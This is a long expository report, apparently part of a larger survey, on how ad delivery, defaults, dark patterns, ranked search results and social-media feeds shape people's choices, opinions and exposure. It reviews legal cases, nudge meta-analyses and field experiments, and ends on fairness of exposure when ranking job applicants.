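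Coverage also counts every ad equally, whether 1,000 people see it or a million. The terms allow Meta to leave 19% of the larger housing ads above the 10% threshold for race, and they don't specify which ones. To estimate how much this could matter, the researchers used about 33,000 political ads from 2024, assuming that spending on housing ads follows a similar pattern. Exempting the largest 19% of these ads would exempt 78.9% of all impressions, compared with 19% if the ads were chosen at random. The researchers offer no evidence that Meta exempts the largest ads, but the reviewer could find out by checking the size of the ads that miss the target.

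A platform can also meet the terms by levelling down, which means reducing one group's exposure without increasing anyone else's. In the first row of the auction table, the ad won 90% of auctions for men and 50% for women. Doubling the bid for women to $8 would raise their figure to 90%, while halving the bid for men to $2 would lower theirs to 50%. Either change would even out the audience, but lowering the bid for men would keep the ad from many of them without showing it to any more women.

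In tests of the hair-product ad, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups in four of the six comparisons. Requiring that an ad's total impressions not fall would prevent the worst of these reductions.

### After June 2026

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* describes an agreement that put Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has since kept the system, loosened it or switched it off. Advertisers would see no difference on their screens, because Meta never told them how the system changed their bids.

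ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded only trivial edits in early September to Meta's help page on housing, job and finance ads, so advertisers probably still have to label such ads. The label used to switch the system on, but requiring it doesn't show that the system still runs.

Someone could check this by repeating all 18 race tests, which would require building the audiences and spending $720 on 36 ads at $20 each.

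### Rulings on job ads in Europe and the United States

European equality bodies have gone further on job ads than American courts. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex when it showed job ads to Dutch Facebook users. Indirect discrimination means that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage without singling it out, so the institute didn't need to find that Meta meant to exclude women.

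The evidence came from Global Witness, a campaign group that paid Facebook to advertise real vacancies using gender-neutral words and pictures. Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the women's rights foundation that brought the case, describes the results in Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026). After about a week, Facebook had shown jobs such as electrician mainly to men, and jobs in teaching and hairdressing mainly to women. The institute found no discrimination by age, although the campaigners had also reported an age skew.

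According to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, the institute accepted this research as enough to raise a presumption of discrimination. Meta then had to rebut that presumption and, as Dotto reported for CNN, failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. This burden matters because outsiders can measure an audience, but only the platform can see the predictions and bids that produced it. Bannor says Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used gender data. Meta also argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

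The institute applied ordinary equal-treatment law and didn't need the EU's AI Act, which separately lists software for targeting job ads as high-risk. The institute's judgments aren't legally binding.

France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025 and gave Meta three months to report what it would do in response. A Meta spokesperson quoted by NDTV said the company disagreed with the decision and was assessing its options.

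No US court appears to have ruled on the delivery of job ads. Real Women in Trucking, a non-profit, complained to the federal job-discrimination agency in December 2022. Claims Journal's *Facebook Job Ads Illegally Discriminate, Female Truckers Say* (2022) reports that some of the ads in the complaint went to audiences more than 99% male. The non-profit chose its examples, so they don't show how common such audiences are. The AARP Foundation, which campaigns for older people, joined the complaint a year later (AARP, 2023).

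In the closest American case, the Equal Rights Center, a civil-rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., in February 2025, alleging that the company steered ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public colleges towards white users. Meta relied partly on Section 230, a federal law that protects online companies from liability for content that other people provide. On 24 July 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams refused to dismiss the case. She reasoned that the alleged harm came from Meta's choice of who saw the ads, not from their content.

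If higher courts agree, a company that only chooses who sees other people's content could be liable for that choice. But the ruling came at an early stage, when a judge has to treat the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the court has not found that Meta discriminated. The claims rest on local civil-rights and consumer law. In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, Brody (2025) expects such laws to matter more as the federal government pulls back from civil-rights enforcement.

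Meta also objected that the complaint didn't say how many Black users in the District had seen the ads, or how many had gone to a for-profit college and done worse as a result. The judge held that this had no bearing on whether the group could sue. It's still a fair question about the evidence, because the audits measured who saw an ad but didn't track whether job seekers who missed one on Facebook also missed the job, or whether the same vacancy was advertised elsewhere, such as on Indeed.

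## How defaults, labels and layout steer choices

A hotel site can influence a booking without changing the order of its list. It can tick the travel insurance box in advance, put a "recommended" badge on one room, or make the cheapest rate harder to select than the others. These are parts of choice architecture, the way a page presents options. A nudge is a change to choice architecture that steers people without removing any option or significantly changing what it costs. Most research on nudges concerns attempts to help people, for example to save more or eat better, but a shop can use the same tools to sell things.

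### Four tools besides order

A default is the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing. Suppose a booking site preselects insurance for €20. Some travellers won't notice, others won't bother to untick the box, and some will read the tick as advice to buy. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain, may also play a part, because unticking the box can feel like giving up cover one already has.

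A default takes effect even if a person never picks it. If the insurance box is already ticked, a traveller who books a room without looking at it also buys insurance.

A "recommended" badge works mainly as implied advice, but it also catches the eye. In the examination model, it can therefore raise both the chance that people look at a room and the room's appeal once they do.

A decoy is an option that few people would choose but that can make another option more attractive. Suppose one room costs €100 and has a rating of 8.0, while another costs €140 and has a rating of 9.0. Choosing between them is hard because one is cheaper and the other is better rated. The site then adds a third room at €150 with a rating of 8.8. Hardly anyone has a reason to book it, because the €140 room is cheaper and better rated, but the comparison makes the €140 room look like a bargain. Psychologists call the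 resulting shift towards the €140 room the attraction effect.

Decoys work better in some settings than in others. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* reports that the attraction effect, and the effect of a well-known nudge, were stronger when the manipulated feature was a better predictor of the outcome people wanted. People can apparently learn to discount an unhelpful cue, much as Fong and colleagues' shoppers learned how far to trust a list, but travellers get feedback on their choices slowly.

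Making an option harder to choose can influence even people who know what they want. If accepting a €3 charge takes one click and refusing it takes three screens, a traveller who values the extra time at €5 will sensibly pay the charge.

### Published experiments and government trials

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, which Mertens and colleagues later corrected to 0.43. At that size, the average person who gets the nudge does more of the encouraged behaviour than about two thirds of those who don't. Defaults had the largest average effect of the nine techniques studied, at 0.62. Mertens and colleagues also estimated that about 15% of nudges backfire.

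Government trials found much smaller effects. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) draws on records, including those of unpublished trials, from two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to public services. The outcome was take-up, the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged, such as getting a vaccine.

| | Academic journals | Government nudge units |
|---|---|---|
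| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Participants | 505,337 | Over 23 million |
| Median number of people per nudge tested | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average take-up without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase from the nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

Much of the gap comes from publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results and leave the rest unpublished. Suppose a nudge truly raises take-up by 1.4 percentage points. In an experiment as imprecise as the typical academic one, a result has to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. About one experiment in eleven would reach that threshold by luck, and those experiments would report an average increase of about 5.5 points. If researchers published only those, the average of the published results would be about four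 times the true effect.

Larger trials would help. In a trial as precise as the typical government one, any increase above about 0.6 points is statistically significant, so a true effect of 1.4 points usually reaches significance without luck. Collecting more papers wouldn't help, because they would all have passed through the same filter. The statistician Andrew Gelman, quoted in jasoncollins.blog's *How big is the effect of a nudge?*, warns that pooling 200 noisy, filtered studies produces a "wildly biased and overconfident" estimate.

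DellaVigna and Linos estimate that academics publish only about a tenth of trials with no significant result. Correcting for this lowers the academic average from 8.7 points to 3.2, with a wide margin of error. In the final version of their analysis, they attribute about 70% of the gap between the academic and government results to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For instance, the academic experiments used more face-to-face contact, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

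### Correcting the average

In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed Mertens and colleagues' data. They combined several statistical models of publication bias, giving more weight to those that predicted the data well. Some studies reported several results, so the researchers also repeated the analysis using only the most precise result from each study.

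| Type of nudge | Uncorrected effect | Corrected effect | Corrected, most precise results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as nutrition labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The paper's title overstates some of these results. For information nudges, the data fit an average effect of zero about 34 times better than a non-zero one. For structure nudges, the data fit both about equally well, and the corrected effect could be anywhere from 0 to 0.43. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied between studies in almost every category, so some nudges may work well even where the average is zero.

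Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the near-zero average depends on the models' assumption that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Since 91% of the measured effects are positive, an average near zero would then mean that many negative results went unpublished. Alternatively, most nudges may do very little and a few may do a lot, in which case few negative results are missing. The published data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

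This is a fair objection to treating zero as settled. Replication Index's next argument is less persuasive. It calculates that the positive effects in Maier and colleagues' model average 0.26, but the positive effects in any spread have a positive average, even if the average across all nudges is zero. The width of the spread is more useful. In that model, the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3, several times their average.

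Newer and larger reviews have also found weaker results after correcting for publication bias. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covered 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and other interventions, and the correction cut the average effect from 0.173 to 0.063. After a similar correction, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that interventions without financial incentives were effective against climate change.

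### Why defaults hold up better

Most nudges work only if people notice them and then act. A reminder to renew a savings plan fails if the recipient doesn't open it. But a default works even on people who pay no attention, and it keeps working without repetition. By contrast, *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, notes that the effect of home energy reports fades by 10 to 20% a year after the reports stop.

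*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also reanalysed the Mertens data and was sceptical of nudges in general, but named defaults as an exception. The statistical evidence for defaults is not very direct. Maier and colleagues' corrected figure for structure nudges mixes defaults with other techniques. DellaVigna and Linos left defaults out of their main comparison to keep its nudges similar to one another, so their average of 1.4 points does not measure the effect of defaults.

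Mertens and colleagues cite the most famous example, a comparison of European countries in which organ-donor registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher where the law registered people by default. But those countries differ in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't show how many of the registered donors would have agreed if asked. An experiment that changes a real default and then measures what people prefer is much more informative.

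### Moving Google users to Bing

Google spends $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and Android devices. It has long argued that competition is "only a click away". To test how much the default matters, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited American desktop users in spring 2024 and recorded their searches through a browser extension (*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2026). The final analysis covers 1,461 people, 96% of whom used Google at the start.

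The researchers randomly assigned Google users to groups. They asked one group to choose a search engine and helped them set it up. They offered a second group money to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose. They offered a third group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then gave them no further instructions.

| Group of Google users | Bing's share of searches near the end of the study |
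|---|---|
| Asked to choose | 2.5% |
| Offered money to try Bing for two weeks, then asked to choose | 22% |
| Offered money to make Bing the default for two days, then left alone | About 40% |

When Google users had to choose a search engine, nearly all chose Google, so they weren't using it only because they hadn't changed a setting. But many who tried Bing liked it more than they had expected, which Google's position as the default had kept them from finding out.

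In the third group, 81% accepted the money. Among those who did, Bing's share fell from 100% to 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Of the people then surveyed who had stayed with Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing. Inertia and preference mattered about equally, but the group had only 136 members, so the survey percentages come from a few dozen people at most.

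People in the second group had to choose a search engine after trying Bing, so inertia can't explain their 22%. The third group's figure was 18 points higher. Those extra points, a bit under half of the group's total, plausibly come from people who would have gone back to Google if someone had asked them to choose. The comparison is rough because more people accepted the two-day offer, and so tried Bing, than accepted the two-week one.

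Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and estimated that the burden of switching was negligible but that 34% of users never gave the choice any attention. If so, making it easier to switch would have little effect on those users.

In the same model, making Bing the default on every browser would raise its market share by 39 percentage points and cost consumers an average of $73 each a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would stay on Bing even though they could switch. If browsers instead started with Bing and asked users to choose after they had tried it, Google's share would fall by 15 points and consumers would be about as well off as before.

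Poor results may not drive users away either. For some Bing users, the extension secretly reversed the order of the unpaid results on each page. These users rated Bing lower, but the researchers detected no significant fall in their use of it. The estimated fall was 3.4 points, and the data are consistent with a fall as large as 9 points.

These results apply to two search engines on desktop computers, and the participants were paid online survey takers. Search engines are also free, and people might pay more attention to a default that cost them money.

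### Dark patterns

A dark pattern is a design that benefits a firm by pushing people into a choice they probably wouldn't otherwise make. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested such designs by offering American adults a fictitious data-protection plan, and revealed the deception afterwards. The control group could accept or decline. In the mild version, the page recommended accepting, and declining took an extra step. The aggressive version made people who tried to decline go through more screens.

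Strahilevitz presented the results to California's privacy regulator, the CPPA (2022). The right-hand column counts people who abandoned the experiment as having declined.

| Version | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

The gap between the two columns implies that about one person in eight dropped out of the aggressive version, but a firm using it would still sell more than three times as many plans as with the plain page. The mild version more than doubled acceptance and drove away only about one person in 25, so a firm that worries about its reputation might prefer it.

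Less educated participants were more vulnerable to the dark patterns. In the control group, education wasn't significantly related to whether people accepted the plan, so a greater desire for it among less educated people doesn't explain the difference.

These effects are far larger than the 1.4-point average in the government trials. Luguri and Strahilevitz combined several tools designed to overcome resistance, while a government letter typically gives people information and leaves them to act on it. The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the recommendation and how much from the extra steps. Participants also didn't have to keep the plan or cancel it later, as real customers would.

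### Testing many layouts on millions of users

The corrected averages weaken the case that any particular badge or reminder does much harm. A regulator who objected to all of them would mostly be targeting designs that have little effect. But a firm can choose a layout that influences people more than the average one does.

Kaiser and colleagues point out that a small effect can add up across many users. On a site with ten million bookings a year, a layout that raised insurance sales by 1.4 percentage points would lead to 140,000 extra policies. At €20 each, they would cost travellers €2.8 million. The amount of harm would depend on how many of the extra buyers were glad to have the cover.

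A firm can also test several layouts and keep the one that sells most. DellaVigna and Linos point out that government agencies can likewise adopt the most successful nudge in a trial, so the average effect understates what testing can achieve. If true effects average 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.3, as in Maier and colleagues' model, the best of ten randomly chosen nudges would have an expected effect of roughly 0.5, larger than the average that started the dispute.

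That figure is probably too high for a single website. The studies behind it range from cafeteria portions to energy bills, and the effects of ten versions of one booking page would differ much less. If their effects had a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of the ten would have an effect of about 0.12, still three times the average. The firm could then test ten variations of that version.

Large sites can detect tiny improvements because they can test each change on so many people. The typical government trial had about 10,000 people per nudge and could reliably detect an increase of 0.8 percentage points. With a million people per version, a similar trial could detect an increase of 0.08 points. Expedia has confirmed that it runs extensive tests of its rankings. But a site that judges layouts by sales will pick whichever one sells most, whether it works by informing people or by wearing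 them down.

This argument rests on arithmetic and on experiments that each tested a few designs. None of the experiments measured what customers lost as a firm repeatedly tested designs over several years. The effect of repeated testing may also be limited, since customers can learn to ignore a misleading badge or leave the site.

The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that people respond more to a nudge when it favours something they already wanted. If that holds for commercial layouts, many of the extra sales would go to willing buyers. The same research found that telling people about a nudge did not change how strongly they responded, so a disclosure notice may not protect unwilling buyers.

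A layout fitted to each person could do more harm than one that everyone sees, because people differ in how easily a design sways them. In the dark-pattern experiment, susceptibility varied with education, and about a third of the search users never paid attention to their default. A site that could recognise inattentive customers could preselect insurance only for them, so the customers most likely to complain would never see the preselected box. This evidence is indirect because neither experiment adapted its design to individuals or tested whether a site could identify the people most likely to give in.

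## Can ranked search results and feeds change opinions and votes?

Someone who looks up a politician online only wants information, and may decide how to vote weeks later without connecting that decision to the order of the search results. Unlike a traveller picking a hotel from a list, who knows they are making a choice, this person has no obvious moment at which to be careful.

Search results that show voters only one side can also affect people who never used the search engine, because everyone has to live with the election result. Those voters will rarely find out that they read only one side, whereas a traveller who books a poor hotel has a bad night and may avoid the site next time.

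### Experiments with biased search results

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments on this question in 2015, in a paper that Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee. In the first four, American participants read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election, and said which candidate they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the two on a mock search engine before saying again how they would vote.

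The search engine offered everyone the same 30 real web pages, six to a screen. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. In some experiments the researchers disguised the bias by moving one page that favoured the other candidate into third or fourth place.

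The fifth experiment took place during India's 2014 general election. It tested three orders of search results, each favouring one of the three main candidates, on undecided voters who had not yet voted. The percentages below cover only the people who saw a biased order.

| Experiment | Participants | Backed the favoured candidate before searching | Backed them after searching | Noticed the bias |
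|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 102 | 46% | 68% | 25% |
| San Diego, opposing page in fourth place | 102 | 44% | 72% | 15% |
| San Diego, opposing page in third place | 102 | 44% | 60% | 0% |
| United States, online, opposing page in third place | 2,100 | 50% | 69% | 9% |
| India, during the election | 2,150 | 34% | 37% | 0.5% |

Epstein and Robertson's figures sound larger than the change in vote share because they measure growth in the number of supporters. In the American online experiment, the favoured candidates went from 701 supporters to 961, a rise of 37.1%, but their share of the vote rose by about 19 percentage points. In India, the number of supporters rose by 10.6% and the vote share by 3.6 points.

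In the online experiment, Gillard gained about 6 points even in the control group, which saw the neutral order, so the pages as a whole seem to have favored her. After adjusting for that, each biased order moved its group by 18 or 19 points.

Participants in the online experiment spent about five minutes on the search engine and clicked mostly on the top results, as people do on real search engines. Someone who reads a few pages from the top of a biased list reads mostly one side, even though the other side's pages are only a few clicks away.

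The figures probably understate how many people noticed the bias. To avoid suggesting bias, the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had bothered people, then looked for mentions of bias in the answers. Noticing the bias also didn't seem to protect people from it. In the online experiment, the 120 who noticed moved at least as far towards the favoured candidate as the rest, though the group was too small to show whether they moved further.

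### How far the results reach

The researchers picked an Australian election so that Americans would have no firm opinions about it, and that choice made a large effect more likely. In the American online sample, the number of supporters grew by 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and by 19.3% among those who knew more. The Indian voters knew their candidates well, and their preferences shifted much less. Ballot order also tends to have a larger effect on voters who know less about the candidates.

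The mock search engine was also the participants' only source of information between the two votes. In a real campaign, voters hear from friends, television and the other candidate's advertisements. The experiments measured preferences stated minutes after reading rather than real votes, and Epstein and Robertson accept that the effect might be temporary. They speculate that repeated exposure would strengthen it, and a later paper, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce larger shifts.

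Their claim that a search company could easily achieve a 20% effect in a real election deserves more suspicion. It relies partly on a recalculation of the Indian result that leaves out 56 people with "oppositional responses" and raises the effect from 10.6% to 19.8%. The arithmetic matches removing 56 people who backed the favoured candidate before the search and abandoned that candidate afterwards, which means counting the supporters the candidate gained but ignoring those the candidate lost. Some of those 56 may have read something that changed their minds, as some of the people who moved the other way surely did.

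Even a small effect could matter in a close race. Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that biased results could overturn in a two-candidate race as

margin = share of voters online × share of those who are undecided × growth in the favoured candidate's supporters

If 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and support among the undecided grows by 25%, the resulting margin is 2 percentage points. With the 10.6% growth measured in India, the margin is about 0.8 points. Both figures assume that all the undecided voters online see the biased results and that the effect lasts until polling day. They estimate what a search company could do by ranking pages this way, and the experiments contain no evidence that any company has done so.

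Warnings only partly reduce the effect of biased search results. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments about the 2015 British election, with 3,600 participants in 39 countries. Without a warning, support for the favoured candidate grew by 39.0%. A banner naming the candidate whom the results favoured cut this to 22.1%, and adding a label to every result cut it to 13.8%. Only alternating between pages that favoured each candidate removed the effect. Alternating is practical with two candidates, but someone must judge which one each page favours.

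The effect also appears outside elections. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all* (Epstein and Li, 2024) used the same method with 1,137 Americans on three other questions. On whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, the share of people holding the view favoured by the search results rose from 50% to 63%. The researchers admitted only people who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic, so the result provides little evidence about changing settled opinions. Epstein is an author of all these papers, and tests by unconnected researchers would be more persuasive than another from the same laboratory.

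### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

People open a social media feed without a question in mind, and the platform decides both which posts to show and in what order. That makes feeds harder to study than search results, because most alternatives to a platform's usual feed add or remove posts as well as reordering them.

Many of the studies measure affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards supporters of the other party. Researchers typically ask people to rate how warmly they feel towards each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100.

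During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting users for three months. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, instead of the usual algorithmic one. A second experiment removed reshared posts. A third, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced how much some of its 23,377 participants saw from sources that shared their politics.

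People given the chronological feed saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less. But Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works, reports no significant change in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Cunningham (2023) points out that "no significant change" means little unless we know how small a change the experiments could detect. By Cunningham's reading, all three experiments rule out effects on affective polarisation above roughly 0.03 standard deviations. American affective polarisation rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, so 0.03 is about the average yearly rise. The results therefore limit how large the effect could be, but don't prove there was none. In one of the experiments, removing reshared posts did have a measurable effect outside the platform, lowering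 people's knowledge of the news by 0.07 standard deviations.

### Moving hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tried a more targeted change in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a study that *Science* published in 2025. They recruited 1,256 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer before the 2024 election. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model scored the political posts for eight kinds of content, such as hostility towards the other party and support for political violence. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight, as about a tenth of the posts in the average feed did.

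The study lasted ten days, with normal feeds for the first three and changed feeds for the other seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds, where people could still scroll to them. Of the feed experiments, this one best isolates the effect of order. In the other experiment, with 529 people, the extension added hostile posts from other participants' feeds.

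People whose feeds had fewer hostile posts near the top felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group did, and people who saw extra hostile posts felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both effects are statistically significant but imprecise. The first could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Around 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

People in the first experiment also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the difference had disappeared when Piccardi and colleagues surveyed them the day after the changes stopped. The same survey included a question about feelings towards the other party, so nobody knows whether the extra two degrees lasted beyond that day.

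The study found no significant change in time spent on X, reposts or likes, though it was too small to rule out a modest drop. Platforms might be able to rank such posts lower without losing much engagement.

A longer test found a similarly small effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit, for six months around the 2024 election. According to the abstract published by the Social Science Research Council, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by an average of 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. People with the alternative feeds spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and they reported more negative experiences. These feeds did more than reorder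 posts. Stafford explains in *Another algorithm is possible* that one added news, and two replaced political posts with others that the researchers hoped would reduce hostility.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the two feeds that X already offered. In summer 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The assignment therefore switched the algorithm on for some people, switched it off for others, and left the rest on the feed they already used.

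The table shows how much the share of people who held each view or followed such accounts changed, in percentage points, compared with similar users who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
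| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. Switching the algorithm on moved people's answers to the questions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction overall. It had no detectable effect on which party they supported or on affective polarisation.

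The last row suggests why the two columns differ. The algorithmic feed showed people more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and some users began following conservative activists they found there. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. Turning the algorithm off doesn't undo this, because users still follow those accounts.

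Another possible explanation is that participants had chosen their original feeds, and people who bother to select a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithmic one. Gauthier and colleagues found that the results held after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but they can't rule out differences in personality.

If the explanation about followed accounts is right, Guess and colleagues removed the Facebook and Instagram algorithms after they had already influenced which friends and accounts people followed. The results suggest that a regulator would change little by making existing users switch to a chronological feed, but they don't show how the algorithms had affected those users over the preceding years.

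### Why the experiments disagree

The choice of comparison feed explains some of the remaining differences. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues targeted only the posts most likely to cause hostility and cut people's exposure to them by 91%. Unsurprisingly, this changed how people felt about the other party, while switching X's whole algorithm did not.

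Changing feeds for longer hasn't produced obviously larger effects. Demoting hostile posts for seven days and showing people alternative feeds for six months both moved feeling-thermometer ratings by about two degrees or less, although the feeds and exact measures differed. Giglietto's *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes another redesigned feed that did not detectably change how extreme people's views were over eight weeks.

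Not every change in opinion is a harm. Someone who thinks inflation and immigration deserve more attention won't mind that X's algorithm led others to agree, and if the feed leaned left, different people would object. The stronger reasons for concern are that a setting chosen by a company shifted people's political views, and that most users had it by default. The evidence that the platforms' own algorithms increase affective polarisation is weaker. The experiments that changed it used rankings designed by researchers, while replacing Meta's or X's algorithm with a chronological feed had no detectable effect on it.

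### What changing one person's feed can't reveal

These field experiments have the same weakness as a booking site's test of a new ranking: any effect the ranking has on both the treatment and control groups does not show up in the comparison. Suppose a feed that rewards angry posts makes its readers one degree colder towards the other party, and also encourages politicians and newspapers to write more angrily, which makes everyone five degrees colder, whatever feed they use. The feed's readers are then six degrees colder in total, but an experiment that switches a few thousand of them to a different feed would measure only one of those degrees.

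Cunningham makes this argument about the 2020 experiments, which changed the feeds of individual users but not those of their friends and family. The experiments also ran for only about six weeks, on average, before the survey, and Facebook had already reduced the amount of partisan content. Cunningham guesses that the effect on society is roughly 10 or 20 times what such experiments would measure. If they measured an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, the effect on society would be 0.3 to 0.6, or between a quarter and a little over half of the rise in American polarisation since 1978. Cunningham also calls the results consistent with social media having caused the entire rise, but that would need a larger multiplier.

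Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of the rise in American polarisation, which had been under way for about 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 polarisation grew fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet, and it hasn't risen consistently in other countries with many social media users. Cable television and talk radio also supply a lot of partisan news. These are stronger reasons to think the total effect is limited than the null results from three months of altered feeds.

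Some researchers have tried to recreate the wider feedback on a small scale by letting some participants' clicks determine what others see. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports that rankings which combined personalisation with a reward for engagement made audiences more polarised and led them to read more extreme content. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes a two-stage experiment in which the rules for selecting content affected how accurate and how polarised a group's beliefs became. These studies can detect effects that spread between users, which the field experiments miss, but they did not include real newspapers or politicians adjusting what they wrote to suit the ranking.

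## When professionals choose from a ranked list of people

A traveller who trusts a bad list of hotels can end up in a bad room, but when a list ranks people, its mistakes can also harm the people on it. A recruiter who trusts a bad list of job applicants may still hire someone good, while a better applicant further down is rejected. Websites also rank freelancers for customers, and some hospitals use software that sorts patients by urgency. Only the chooser can overrule these lists, so the people on them depend on how well the chooser reviews the ranking.

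### How a small gap in scores becomes a large gap in exposure

Suppose six people apply for a job as a software engineer. A ranker predicts the chance that an employer would find each of them suitable, and sorts them from highest to lowest. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, use an example much like this one, with a common formula for the exposure that each position brings:

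exposure = 1 / log₂(1 + position)

| Position | Applicant | Score | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.36 |

The men get an average exposure of about 0.71 and the women 0.39. The men therefore get 1.8 times as much exposure, although the two groups' average scores differ by only 0.03.

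Singh and Joachims suggest that a fair ranking would give each group exposure in proportion to its average score:

exposure of group A / score of group A = exposure of group B / score of group B

In the table, this ratio is 0.88 for the men and 0.50 for the women. The two would be equal if the men had an average exposure of 0.56 and the women 0.54. No single order of the six applicants produces those averages, so the ranker has to vary the order from one employer to the next. It could produce them by putting the men first for 53% of employers and the women first for the rest. If a list's usefulness is the sum of each applicant's score times their exposure, the lists would be about 0.5% less useful to employers on average. Singh and Joachims' algorithm searches for the mix of orders that reduces usefulness least.

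They also consider a simpler rule that gives both groups equal exposure whatever their scores. That rule would work well here. But if the women had scored 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, it would produce the same mix of rankings, and roughly every second applicant on the list would be unsuitable.

One weakness of the proportional rule is that it takes the scores as given. A score of 0.79 means that 79% of employers would find the applicant suitable. Singh and Joachims note that a gap of 0.03 could arise because 3% of employers are prejudiced against women, in which case the rule would build that prejudice into the ranking. The rule also doesn't correct unequal exposure between individuals in the same group. With the 53% mix above, the first man still gets about 1.7 times as much exposure as the third, though his score is only 0.02 higher.

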